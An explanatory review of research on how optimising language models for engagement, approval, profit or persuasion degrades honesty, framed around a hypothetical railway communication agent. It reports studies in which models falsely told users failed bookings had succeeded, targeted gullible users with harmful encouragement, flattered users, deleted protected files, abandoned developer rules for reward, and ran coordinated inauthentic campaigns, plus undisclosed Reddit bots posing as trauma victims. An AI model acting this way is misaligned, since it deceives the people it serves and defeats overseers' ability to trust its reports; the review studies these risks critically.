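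In the only part of the study with a human audience, El and Zou showed people 49 pairs of sales pitches and asked which pitch in each pair made them more likely to buy. Llama wrote one pitch before training and the other after training with text feedback. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% among the simulated customers. The statistical test treats the 925 choices as independent, but they came from 38 people who each answered about 24 questions, so the result is less certain than its p-value of 0.00016 implies. It still supports the claim that training on simulated customers can make a pitch more persuasive to real ones, but it can't show that real people reward false claims, because nobody recorded which of the winning pitches contained any.

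El and Zou acknowledge that real users know things about the world and may punish fabrication, which could reduce the harm. Railway passengers can see that no train has come, but they often cannot check a claim about the cause of the delay or the time of the next repair.

It is unknown whether larger models would behave the same way. El and Zou also trained GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but they report only its win rates. In the social media task with the original audience, its win rate rose 1.7 points with rejection fine-tuning and fell 1.0 point with text feedback. OpenAI's service rejected the election task as unsafe but accepted the other two, so at least one developer restricted training for campaign persuasion but not training a model to collect likes.

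### Approval from users, profit from buyers

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) appeared a year before *Moloch's Bargain* and examined training a model on approval from the person it is talking to. Chatbot companies can collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users for free, so these ratings are tempting training data. The researchers used simulated users to rate answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained the model on the ratings, and repeated the process with the updated model.

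One of the four settings resembles customer service at a railway. A user asked the assistant to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted the error. After training, the assistant often told users that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk them out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

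In the other settings, the model learned to encourage drug use, violence or theft when users wanted encouragement, to leave out the drawbacks of risky choices, and to agree with extreme political opinions. These behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training, although the original model had almost never shown them. Google's Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful after the same training.

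Williams and colleagues then changed the proportion of users who rewarded harmful answers. In simulated therapy conversations, a short background text described each user as either gullible or independent, and only the gullible users gave good ratings for harmful encouragement. Even when gullible users made up just 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged harmful behaviour only in them. The model's scores on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) were often no worse than before training. If 2% of the rail agent's 400 daily answers were harmful in this way, an employee who read 20 answers at random would have only about a one in three chance of seeing any of them.

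Two remedies worked poorly. Adding general safety examples until they made up as much as three quarters of the training data improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harm in the therapy conversations. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the false confirmations, but the assistant learned to steer more users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

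These results depend heavily on the simulated users. Williams and colleagues chose settings in which they expected harmful answers to earn good ratings, and they call one of them unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows what a model can learn if some users reward harm. It does not estimate how many real users do, or how real users would rate a public reply instead of a private conversation.

No other team seems to have repeated El and Zou's experiment. The closest independent study, *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), rewarded models for profit instead of approval. Pairs of models haggled over everyday goods such as rice or soap. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to get the best price, and GPT-5.2 rated the honesty of its claims from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful even against its own interest). Training lowered honesty by about 0.35 points for a buyer and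 by up to 0.72 for a seller. One trained seller pushed the average price so high that the buyer would have been better off not buying.

The comparison with public communication is loose, because some concealment is normal in bargaining. Even untrained commercial models scored only 1.0 to 1.3, the range for misleading but technically true statements, when they knew the other side's limit and the other side didn't know theirs. Miceli-Barone and colleagues got a more relevant result when they trained one model to play both buyer and seller. The two sides closed fewer deals, and their combined gain fell by up to 14% of what was available. As in the prisoner's dilemma between the railway and the coach company, the two sides together did worse after each had learned to pursue its own advantage. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) found that persuasion as a goal has a similar effect on accuracy. In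 their paper, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, they report that rewarding persuasion alone more than quadrupled the number of fabrications.

### Adapting to feedback without training

All these experiments changed the model's parameters. The rail agent reuses its best-scoring posts as examples without changing the parameters. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, notes that reward hacking can occur either way.

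The difference between training and adapting in use affects who can cause the problem and who can fix it. Training requires either the model's parameters or a developer's fine-tuning service, and it produces a new version that the operator can test before release. Its effects remain when the feedback stops. Adapting in use requires only a record of past results, so an operator can set it up with any commercial model, perhaps without thinking of it as optimisation. Deleting the record removes the effect. However, the agent's behaviour can change after every update to the record, so a test before launch is less useful for predicting what the agent will do a month later.

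Alexander Pan and three colleagues named this problem in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024). "In-context" refers to the text that a model receives along with a request. According to Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LCO*, Pan's team used GPT-4 as an agent that repeatedly revised tweets to increase engagement, and the tweets became more toxic. In another task, an agent based on the older GPT-3.5 tried to delete protected files in order to finish its job. Wan and colleagues express the pattern as two inequalities:

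*H*(later) > *H*(first) and *S*(later) < *S*(first)

*H* is how well the agent does its task, and *S* is how safely it behaves. Both conditions have to hold, because an agent that gets worse at everything is just performing badly overall.

Wan and colleagues reran the tweet task on four models. They used GPT-3.5 to score engagement and Google's Perspective software to score toxicity, then counted the runs in which toxicity tended to rise from one revision to the next. If toxicity only drifted at random, about half the runs would show a rise.

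| Model | Runs with rising toxicity |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68.8% |
| GPT-4 | 76.0% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 85.0% |

The two GPT models also took part in a competitive version, in which every agent saw the most engaging tweet from each round and used it for the next. Toxicity rose in 50.0% of runs for GPT-3.5 and 68.9% for GPT-4. Both figures are lower than when the agents worked alone, so the experiment does not support the idea that competition makes toxicity worse. Wan and colleagues nevertheless interpret the GPT-4 figure as evidence that competition reinforces harm. Toxicity is also not a direct measure of honesty, since a rude tweet can be accurate.

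Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested models in situations closer to ordinary customer service. They gave models a memory of earlier actions and the ratings that followed, and then a new request. In one example, an agent whose refunds had earned good ratings offered a refund to a customer who hadn't asked for one. In another, a medical agent whose memory favoured reassurance told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Across 40 such cases, leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed the high-scoring pattern against the interests of the user or the business more than 60% of the time. Shao and colleagues wrote these memories by hand, so the rate doesn't predict how often real ratings would mislead an agent. They saw similar results when the agent built its own memory from simulated conversations.

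The problem persists in more capable models. *COBALT* (2026) tested programming models with feedback that was sometimes wrong, so a model with a correct program had to leave it unchanged despite the feedback. Even the newest models tested often changed correct programs. The rail agent would face similar pressure whenever passengers reacted badly to an accurate answer, for example that no more trains would run that night.

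*Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) reports that agents that initially followed their developers' rules quickly abandoned them when breaking them kept bringing rewards. Rule-breaking could also spread when other agents imitated one that had succeeded by it. If a railway shared its best-scoring posts among several agents, they could imitate one another in the same way.

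## Simulations of agents running a campaign together

Suppose the railway runs ten agents, one for each region, and asks them all to win support for a fare rise. They can repeat one argument in ten wordings, re-share one another's posts, and publish at the same moment so that the topic seems widely discussed. They can also distort their own feedback. If each agent re-shares everything the other nine publish, every post has nine reactions before any passenger has read it. An agent that learns from engagement will learn partly from its teammates' reactions, and the railway's engagement figures will rise even if nobody has changed their mind about fares.

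### Ten campaign agents among forty users

Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, built a simulated social network modelled on X to study how such agents coordinate. Ten campaign agents promoted a political candidate and a hashtag that only they knew at the start. Another 40 agents played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election. Half of these agents leaned towards the campaign's politics and half against. All 50 agents ran on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model than those El and Zou trained. Each simulation lasted 50 rounds, in which agents could post, comment, re-share, follow others or stay silent.

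The campaign agents worked under three conditions:

- **Common goal:** each agent knew the objective but not who else was pursuing it.
- **Known teammates:** the instructions also named the other nine agents.
- **Collective decisions:** every five rounds, the agents also reviewed the campaign's results in private and made three recommendations each. A separate agent counted the recommendations and sent back the five most popular as a shared strategy.

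Orlando and colleagues ran each condition ten times. In the preprint, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) had reported only three runs of each.

Network density is the share of possible links that the campaign agents actually used. A link runs from one agent to another whose posts it has commented on or re-shared, so ten agents have 10 × 9 = 90 possible links. To measure similarity of text, software turned each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compared the lists in pairs:

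similarity(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The result is close to 1 when two posts mean nearly the same thing. Shared amplification applies the same formula to the sets of posts that two agents re-shared. In the table below, hashtag uptake is the share of original posts that contained the hashtag.

| Measure | Common goal | Known teammates | Collective decisions | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
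| Network density | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.45–0.47 |
| Similarity of text | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.64 |
| Shared amplification | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Hashtag uptake, all posts | 42% | 47% | 54% | not given separately |

Orlando and colleagues report as their main finding that agents who merely knew their teammates coordinated nearly as much as agents who deliberated. This holds for network density, where agents who knew their teammates used about 81 of the 90 links and deliberating agents used about 78. It holds less well for the other measures. Knowing one's teammates produced only about a fifth of the gain in text similarity that deliberation produced, and well under half of the gains in shared amplification and hashtag uptake. In a single larger simulation with 500 agents, those who knew their teammates matched deliberating agents on text similarity but again fell well short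 on shared amplification.

The table also shows how much the agents coordinated when they shared only a goal. Even campaign agents that didn't know one another wrote far more similar posts than ordinary users did, as expected when ten copies of one model promote the same candidate. They also directed 83% of their re-shares at one another's posts, and 96% when they knew who their teammates were. Any engagement count that included these re-shares would partly measure the campaign's own activity. One agent said it wanted to re-share a post because "it has already gained engagement from several teammates".

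The effect on ordinary users is less clear. They re-shared the average campaign post 0.75 times under the common goal, 1.02 times with known teammates and 1.19 times with collective decisions, but they didn't comment more, and the campaign's audience became no more diverse. The re-share averages and hashtag figures are identical to those in the preprint, although most other results changed when the number of runs rose from three to ten, so they probably still describe the original three runs. The hashtag figures also include the campaign agents' own posts. Under the common goal, hashtag uptake had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points between runs, which is more than the 12-point difference in the table. The preprint also notes that a user who adopts a hashtag doesn't necessarily endorse the campaign.

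A more serious problem is that agents in the known-teammates condition were also ordered to coordinate and told that "coordination is not optional". These instructions are printed in the paper's appendix, although Orlando and colleagues write that the conditions differed only in the information that agents had. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of knowing one's teammates from the effect of being ordered to work with them. That would require a fourth condition in which agents received only the names.

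People also decided far more than the university's publicity suggests. The full headline of Ballon's article for the university, *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns*, ends with "Without Human Direction", but Ballon explains that a person sets the goal and designates the team before the agents take over. In the experiment, the researchers also told each campaign agent that it was a state-sponsored operative in an influence campaign, and the agents worked out tactics for that covert campaign. The study doesn't show that agents with an ordinary publicity goal would start a covert campaign, and it did not measure whether the campaign agents' posts were true.

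### When coordination deceives

Coordination is a normal part of public communication. When the railway's ten regional accounts publish the same strike notice under its name, readers can see that one organisation is speaking. But if ten accounts pose as unconnected passengers who welcome a fare rise, readers will mistake one organisation's view for that of ten people. This is manufactured consensus. It deceives readers even when every sentence is true, so fact-checking each post would not reveal it.

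In *Puppets or partners?*, Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026) examine a harder case that they call cyborg propaganda. A campaign's software writes a different message for each supporter, in that person's style, and the supporters post the messages from their personal accounts. The supporters are real people who have agreed to take part, so the deception is only about where the messages came from and whether they are independent of one another. Meta's 2018 definition of coordinated inauthentic behaviour could cover some of this, since it included groups that "mislead others about who they are or what they're doing". Meta has since narrowed its focus to hostile actors, according to research that Kunst and colleagues cite.

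They also present the case in favour. Residents who oppose a company's plans may be inaudible one by one, and AI can help people who hold an opinion but struggle to put it into words. Under an authoritarian government, thousands of simultaneous messages may protect each dissident from being singled out. Kunst and colleagues accept this defence only under four conditions:

- Poor groups can use the tools on much the same terms as rich ones.
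- Participants can find out who is behind a message, who pays for it and what it is for.
- Participants can substantially change the text.
- The organiser is identifiable and follows the same disclosure rules as other political spenders.

They conclude that the commercial tools fail all four. They rely largely on marketing material, leaked documents and press investigations, which are better evidence of what the tools are built for than of how every customer uses them. The conditions also do little for the audience, since the first three protect rival groups and participants, and only the last would help a reader discover that a hundred neighbours had posted at one organiser's request.

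A railway would face this question if it gave its staff AI-written praise to post on their personal accounts. Even if each employee sincerely agreed with the text, readers would need to know that the employer had supplied it, because otherwise they would count each post as a separate opinion.

### The warning about AI swarms

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* in January 2026, is the best-known warning about automated campaigns. Its 22 authors include computer scientists, psychologists and the journalist Maria Ressa. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared objectives while varying their tone and content, and adapt to reactions in real time. A swarm also needs little human oversight and can work on several platforms.

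Schroeder and colleagues worry most about false agreement. People often judge an opinion by how many others seem to hold it, which makes sense only if those others reached it independently. If 60 of the 100 accounts in a discussion belong to one campaign, a reader sees at most 41 independent voices, counting the campaign as one. The researchers also warn that swarms could harass journalists and politicians until they withdraw from public life, and could fill the web with invented material that later language models learn from. They describe these harms as conditional, and more likely where platforms reward engagement over authenticity.

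In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran an operation on Twitter, but 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues use the case to illustrate how reliance on human labour limits such campaigns, a constraint AI could remove. But the campaign may also have failed because political opinions are hard to change, in which case making messages cheaper and faster to produce would help less.

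They propose several remedies and acknowledge problems with most of them.

| Remedy | Problem that Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge |
|---|---|
| Continuous detection of coordinated accounts, with public audits | Swarms can learn to imitate genuine grassroots movements |
| Optional warnings and filters for users | Swarms can file false reports against their opponents |
| Stronger proof that a person is behind an account | Many people lack identity documents, and dissidents need anonymity |
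| Openly labelled AI agents that answer manipulation | Governments could use them to suppress dissent |
| Legal duties for platforms | Governments could enforce them selectively |

They also suggest an international network of researchers to collect evidence of manipulation, and measures to reduce the profits of people who sell it, such as discounting artificial engagement when ranking posts or sharing revenue. An operator could do much the same without waiting for a law. If the railway excluded its own agents' reactions from its engagement figures, the agents could no longer improve those figures by re-sharing one another's posts.

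Detection looks promising in Orlando and colleagues' simulation, because the campaign agents re-shared the same posts far more often than ordinary users did. Ballon reports that the researchers want platforms to look for such joint behaviour and pay less attention to the content of individual posts. But the simulation included no self-organised group of sincere supporters, so it can't show how often a detector would mistake a real residents' campaign for a swarm. Luca Luceri, a co-author of the study, told Ballon that platforms may also hesitate to remove automated accounts because doing so shrinks their user numbers.

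Schroeder, the warning's lead author, published *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* with Lutscher and colleagues in October 2026. They found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed operations to come first, in which people supply strategy, local knowledge and access to accounts while AI supplies volume, translation and variety. The campaigns that Kunst and colleagues describe are therefore a more immediate concern than fully autonomous swarms.

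### Later tests of automated campaigns

If coordination is dangerous because many voices are more convincing than one, several accounts should persuade better than a single account when people see the same number of messages. Usman and Williamson (2026) tested this in simulations in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, and fixed their analysis in advance. Groups of 12 simulated users discussed questions of platform policy, such as whether to label AI content. Either one account argued for one side, or four accounts shared the work. In both conditions, each user saw one campaign post in each of five rounds, so every campaign had 12 × 5 = 60 views.

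Usman and Williamson scored opinions from −3 to +3. The four accounts moved users 0.057 points further than the single account did with the four smaller models in the main test, but 0.040 points less with three larger models. Both differences could easily be due to chance, so simply spreading a message over more accounts gave no reliable advantage. But the test leaves out much of what real campaigns gain from coordination, including wider reach and the chance to surround one reader with several agreeing voices.

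More alarmingly, *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) reports that coordinated agents produced measurable shifts in simulated beliefs, which soon stabilised. Researchers can attribute such a shift to coordination only if they hold exposure equal, as Usman and Williamson did. Otherwise, the shift may come from more messages.

The largest of these tests is *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026). It placed 1,000 campaign agents among 10,000 simulated users and compared each run with a matching run that had no campaign. The outcome was the extra movement in the campaign's direction:

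*L* = (change with the campaign) − (change without it)

On a scale from 0 to 10, support for eating insects and trust in Russia each rose by an extra 0.13 points, and trust in public institutions fell by an extra 0.34. Each result is an average over 13 pairs of runs and is very unlikely to be due to chance.

These numbers depend on how the simulation represents persuasion. A language model rated each post that reached a user, and a formula, rather than the user's own judgment, then changed the user's belief score. The formula, which Olejnik and colleagues chose beforehand, multiplied factors such as the post's rated persuasiveness and the user's trust in its source. Once the agents could write relevant posts and get them seen, belief scores were almost certain to move, and the size of that movement reflects the formula as much as the campaign.

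The experiment shows that agents can carry a simulated campaign from planning to evaluation without a person choosing each action. The newsletter article *We ran the first fully autonomous end-to-end information operation* (TechLetters) concludes that AI systems can now operate an entire information campaign, but also says that the researchers set the target, the direction of change and the limits before each run. The paper, however, states that its results do not estimate real-world persuasion or operational effectiveness.

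### Simulated users and real publics

Simulated opinions can change without any campaign. Nasim and Fay (2026), in *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, had groups of language-model agents discuss eight claims, some false, some contested and some well supported. Even when nobody tried to influence them, the groups consistently lost diversity of opinion, and their average view often drifted. On some claims, this drift made up a sizeable part of a campaign's apparent effect. Comparing only the opinions before and after a campaign can therefore lead researchers to attribute changes to the campaign that would have happened anyway. *IO Factory* avoids this error by subtracting the results of a run without a campaign.

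The simulated users were still unrealistic after Nasim and Fay subtracted the drift. Their opinions tended to move towards the better-supported side of a claim, whichever side the campaign was on. The campaign agents also did not always argue their assigned position, especially when it contradicted established evidence. This reluctance might protect the public if a company gave its agent a dishonest brief, but in a simulation it can make a campaign look weak when the agent never really ran it.

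Language models also seem to agree unusually readily when they simulate citizens. In a pilot, Nasim and Fay let agents choose their own opening opinions. Every agent hedged and scored exactly neutral, so the researchers had to assign disagreements to get a debate. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) notes that simulated social media users often converge on a consensus, while real platforms are known for conflict. Nasim and Fay also cite a comparison with human discussions on more than a hundred topics, in which groups of language models converged too much.

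These habits could bias a simulation in either direction. Simulated users who agree too readily would make a campaign look more powerful than it is, and those drawn towards accepted facts would make a false campaign look weaker than it is. Researchers can't correct for this without knowing how real people respond to the same messages.

Real people also bring knowledge and relationships from outside the platform. A passenger who has waited an hour in the cold may not believe cheerful posts from ten accounts, or may believe them until a friend points out that all ten accounts joined last week. Experiments with people are needed to measure how often such accounts succeed. One such experiment placed undisclosed AI accounts among the users of a real forum.

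## Experiments with human audiences

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on the Reddit forum r/changemyview without telling its users. People there post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to the author of any reply that changes their mind. The researchers built their system to do well on this measure of persuasion. Most other experiments with people use paid participants who know they are in a study. These experiments are less realistic but allow cleaner comparisons.

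### Undisclosed accounts on a debate forum

The Zurich team described its method in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). Software removed posts that required knowledge of recent events, then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, language models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received the author's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the author's earlier posts. The third condition used a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had won deltas.

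For each post, the system wrote 16 replies, a language model judged them in a knockout tournament, and an account posted the winner. The rail agent similarly selects from ten drafts, but by predicted engagement.

| Source of the comments | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised condition | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Generic condition | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Model trained on successful comments | 9.0% | 5–14% |
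| Human users | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The team concluded that its accounts were three to six times as persuasive as human users. Profiling the post authors, the most intrusive part of the design, made no clear difference to persuasiveness.

The size of the advantage is uncertain. The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the analysis covers only 478 because the team dropped every post that was later deleted. If people who resist persuasion delete their posts more often, the remaining posts overstate how persuasive the accounts were. The Decoder reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or 7.7%, which is still almost three times the human rate. The human rate is also an imperfect comparison, since people choose which posts to answer and may put little effort into a comment.

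A language model wrote the accounts' comments, so any personal identity they claimed was false. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments after Reddit allowed the forum's moderators to release them. They found that 43% claimed a personal identity, such as a profession, an ethnicity or an experience of trauma. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others.

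According to the extended abstract, a researcher reviewed every comment to prevent harmful or unethical content. If so, human review did not prevent deception, because the reviewers approved hundreds of comments with invented identities. The reviewers belonged to the research team, whose experiment depended on that deception.

It is unclear whether the false identities won any deltas, because they were not randomly assigned and the released comments don't show which condition or model produced each one. The persuasion goal may not have been the only cause of the false identities. Jaidka and Ahmed report that at least some of the models were instructed to disregard ethical implications.

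The Zurich team informed the moderators in March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the forum in April. They objected that people had not come to debate with AI or take part in experiments. According to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025), they also disputed the need for the study, since OpenAI had used the forum's data to test persuasion without involving unwitting users. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst said that researchers must inform participants about risks even when the risks are low. The team replied that the subject was important enough to justify the study "even if it meant disobeying the rules".

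Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands against the university and the researchers, 404 Media reported in *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers*. The university's ethics committee formally warned the project's leader but judged the risks minimal and did not require the team to withhold its results, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The team decided not to publish the results.

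Responsibility was hard to assign even afterwards. Swissinfo reports that the ethics committee had seen plans for four tests in April 2024, and that only this one involved AI bots. Reports also differ on how well the deception worked. The team wrote that no users ever said they suspected AI, but Reddit told Research Live that it had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*).

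### Persuasion and factual accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports the largest test of how persuasion relates to accuracy. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. They also used AI to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. In a sample of these claims, the AI's ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

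The models received one of eight instructions on how to persuade, such as telling stories or appealing to moral values. The most effective instruction, to provide facts and evidence, moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions that led to more factual claims also tended to be more persuasive. The AI fact-checker rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not.

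However, the models were less accurate when they made more factual claims. When instructed to use evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. Conversations with the evidence instruction therefore contained about twice as many accurate claims but more than four times as many inaccurate ones.

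Some of the methods that Hackenburg and colleagues tested raised persuasion at the expense of accuracy, but others did not.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on the share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best of at least 12 replies (Llama models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Training on successful conversations (Llama models) | +0.3 points (not significant) | +4.9 points |
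| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Telling the largest Llama model to fabricate | −0.7 points (not significant) | −2.5 points |

The experiment in the first row comes closest to the rail agent's design. At every turn, a scoring model predicted which of at least 12 replies would be most persuasive, and the participant saw only that one. This selection reduced accuracy by only about two percentage points, whereas in the invented best-of-ten example it raised the share of overstated answers from 10% to as much as 65%. One likely reason for the smaller effect is that replies from the same model tend to share mistakes. The experiment also selected replies for persuasiveness, and selecting them for likes might favour different errors.

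The study in the second row complicates El and Zou's result. Both teams trained models on texts that had persuaded real or simulated people, but in this study accuracy rose. This may be because the successful conversations came from many models, some of them stronger than the Llama models trained on them.

Hackenburg and colleagues think inaccuracy is more likely a by-product of persuasion than a cause of it. Once they accounted for the total number of claims, they found no sign that conversations with more false claims were more persuasive. Instructing the model to fabricate didn't increase persuasion either, although this was a weak test because it made only 2.5% more of the claims inaccurate. If false claims add nothing, an operator could remove them and lose little persuasion. To test this directly, researchers could remove the false claims from fact-heavy conversations and measure whether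 people still changed their minds.

In later studies, true claims seem to persuade better on average, but well-argued false ones can still persuade people. In an experiment reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), advisers who argued for a true position persuaded people more often than those who argued for a false one. The difference was clear for human advisers but fell just short of statistical significance for AI advisers (p = 0.06). However, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Danry and colleagues in which deliberately misleading AI explanations could persuade more than accurate ones.

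The advantage of fact-heavy arguments may also depend on the model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested a similar instruction on two American issues, the minimum wage and university fees for undocumented students, and found that its effect varied.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, examined how the quantity of text affects persuasion. AI out-persuaded elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. AI also raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional canvassers, so its influence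 extends beyond survey answers.

These findings suggest that a short public reply from the rail operator will probably persuade less than a long conversation. In the 2025 study, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. Participants were paid to stay for at least two exchanges, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average, longer than most passengers will spend discussing fares with a railway.

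### What engagement ranking selects

Persuasion and engagement are different goals, because people often react to a post without changing their minds. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, studied engagement on Twitter in February 2023. For each of 806 American users, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the platform's ranking would have shown, and also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from.

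The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations each. Users felt worse about their political opponents after reading them.

Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets chosen by the ranking, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the newest ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranking switched on. Time spent was therefore a poor guide to what people said they wanted, at least in politics.

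Milli and colleagues did not measure whether the tweets were true, so their results concern fairness and civility more than accuracy. Participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they rated tweets one at a time instead of scrolling. The study also compared feeds at a single moment. Milli and colleagues cite a longer experiment on Facebook and Instagram in which ranking had no significant effect on hostility between political camps.

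Ranking also distorts the numbers a communication agent learns from. Suppose the rail agent posts a calm explanation of a strike and an angry attack on the union. The platform predicts more reactions to the attack and shows it to more people. The figures below are invented.

| Post | Views | Viewers who react | Reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm explanation | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
| Attack on the union | 3,000 | 3% | 90 |

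Viewers are only one and a half times as likely to react to the attack, but the agent records four and a half times as many reactions. If it reuses its best-scoring posts as examples, it will treat the attack as far more successful than viewers' behaviour justifies. Dividing reactions by views removes much of this distortion but not all, because the platform also chooses viewers who are likely to react. Neither figure shows how many people wished they hadn't seen the attack.

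Milli and colleagues also simulated an alternative to engagement ranking, in which people are asked what they want to see. From the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated, they built a feed of the ten that the person valued most. It contained less anger and hostility than the engagement feed, but hostility fell mainly because users saw fewer attacks on their own side, while attacks on their opponents stayed about as common. Ranking by people's considered preferences can therefore favor one-sided content even when it doesn't favor anger.

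### Agreement that people like

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found a similar problem in private advice. They first tested 11 language models on 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which the forum had judged that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of the posts.

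They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either defended or criticised their behaviour. On a seven-point scale, the people it defended rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right than those it criticised. They also rated their willingness to apologise or make amends 0.49 points lower. In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in someone else's conflict, and both effects were larger.

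In the live conversations, people still rated the flattering model's answers 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. They also trusted it more. A developer or operator that measures success by ratings or repeat use would therefore have a reason to keep the flattery.

The comparison exaggerates how far people prefer flattery to honest advice. In the preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report instructing the critical model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". A friend giving honest advice would rarely be so harsh. The experiments had no neutral condition, partly because people often took neutral answers as approval. Each participant rated only one model, so nobody chose between the two. A tactful answer that explained the other person's view might score as well as flattery and do less damage.

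The rail agent faces a milder version of this choice when a passenger complains about a penalty fare. If it learns from passengers' ratings, it may score better by siding with the passenger against the conductor than by explaining the rule. A public reply also reaches other passengers, who may learn the wrong rule from it.

### What disclosure changes

Disclosure means telling an audience that AI produced a message or account, and for whom. Most experiments have tested only the disclosure of AI use, and they suggest that an AI label lowers trust more reliably than it lowers influence. The review *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted individuals and organisations less after learning that they had used AI. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels made content seem less accurate but had limited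 other effects.

In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, all participants read advice written by AI, but the researchers told half that a person had written it. Those who believed it came from AI trusted it less and rated it lower, but flattering advice affected their judgment just as much. An operator that labels its messages as AI-written may therefore lose some trust while giving its audience little protection. This gives operators a reason to avoid labels unless the law requires them or audiences punish concealment.

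Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether it helps to reveal a chatbot's purpose as well as the fact that it is AI. In July 2026, shortly before European rules on identifying chatbots took effect, 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot used a newer OpenAI model and the most persuasive instruction from the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues. A third of the participants saw no label, a third saw a prominent AI label, and a third saw the label with the chatbot's instructions. Those instructions included the position it would defend, its method, and a direction to hide its goal.

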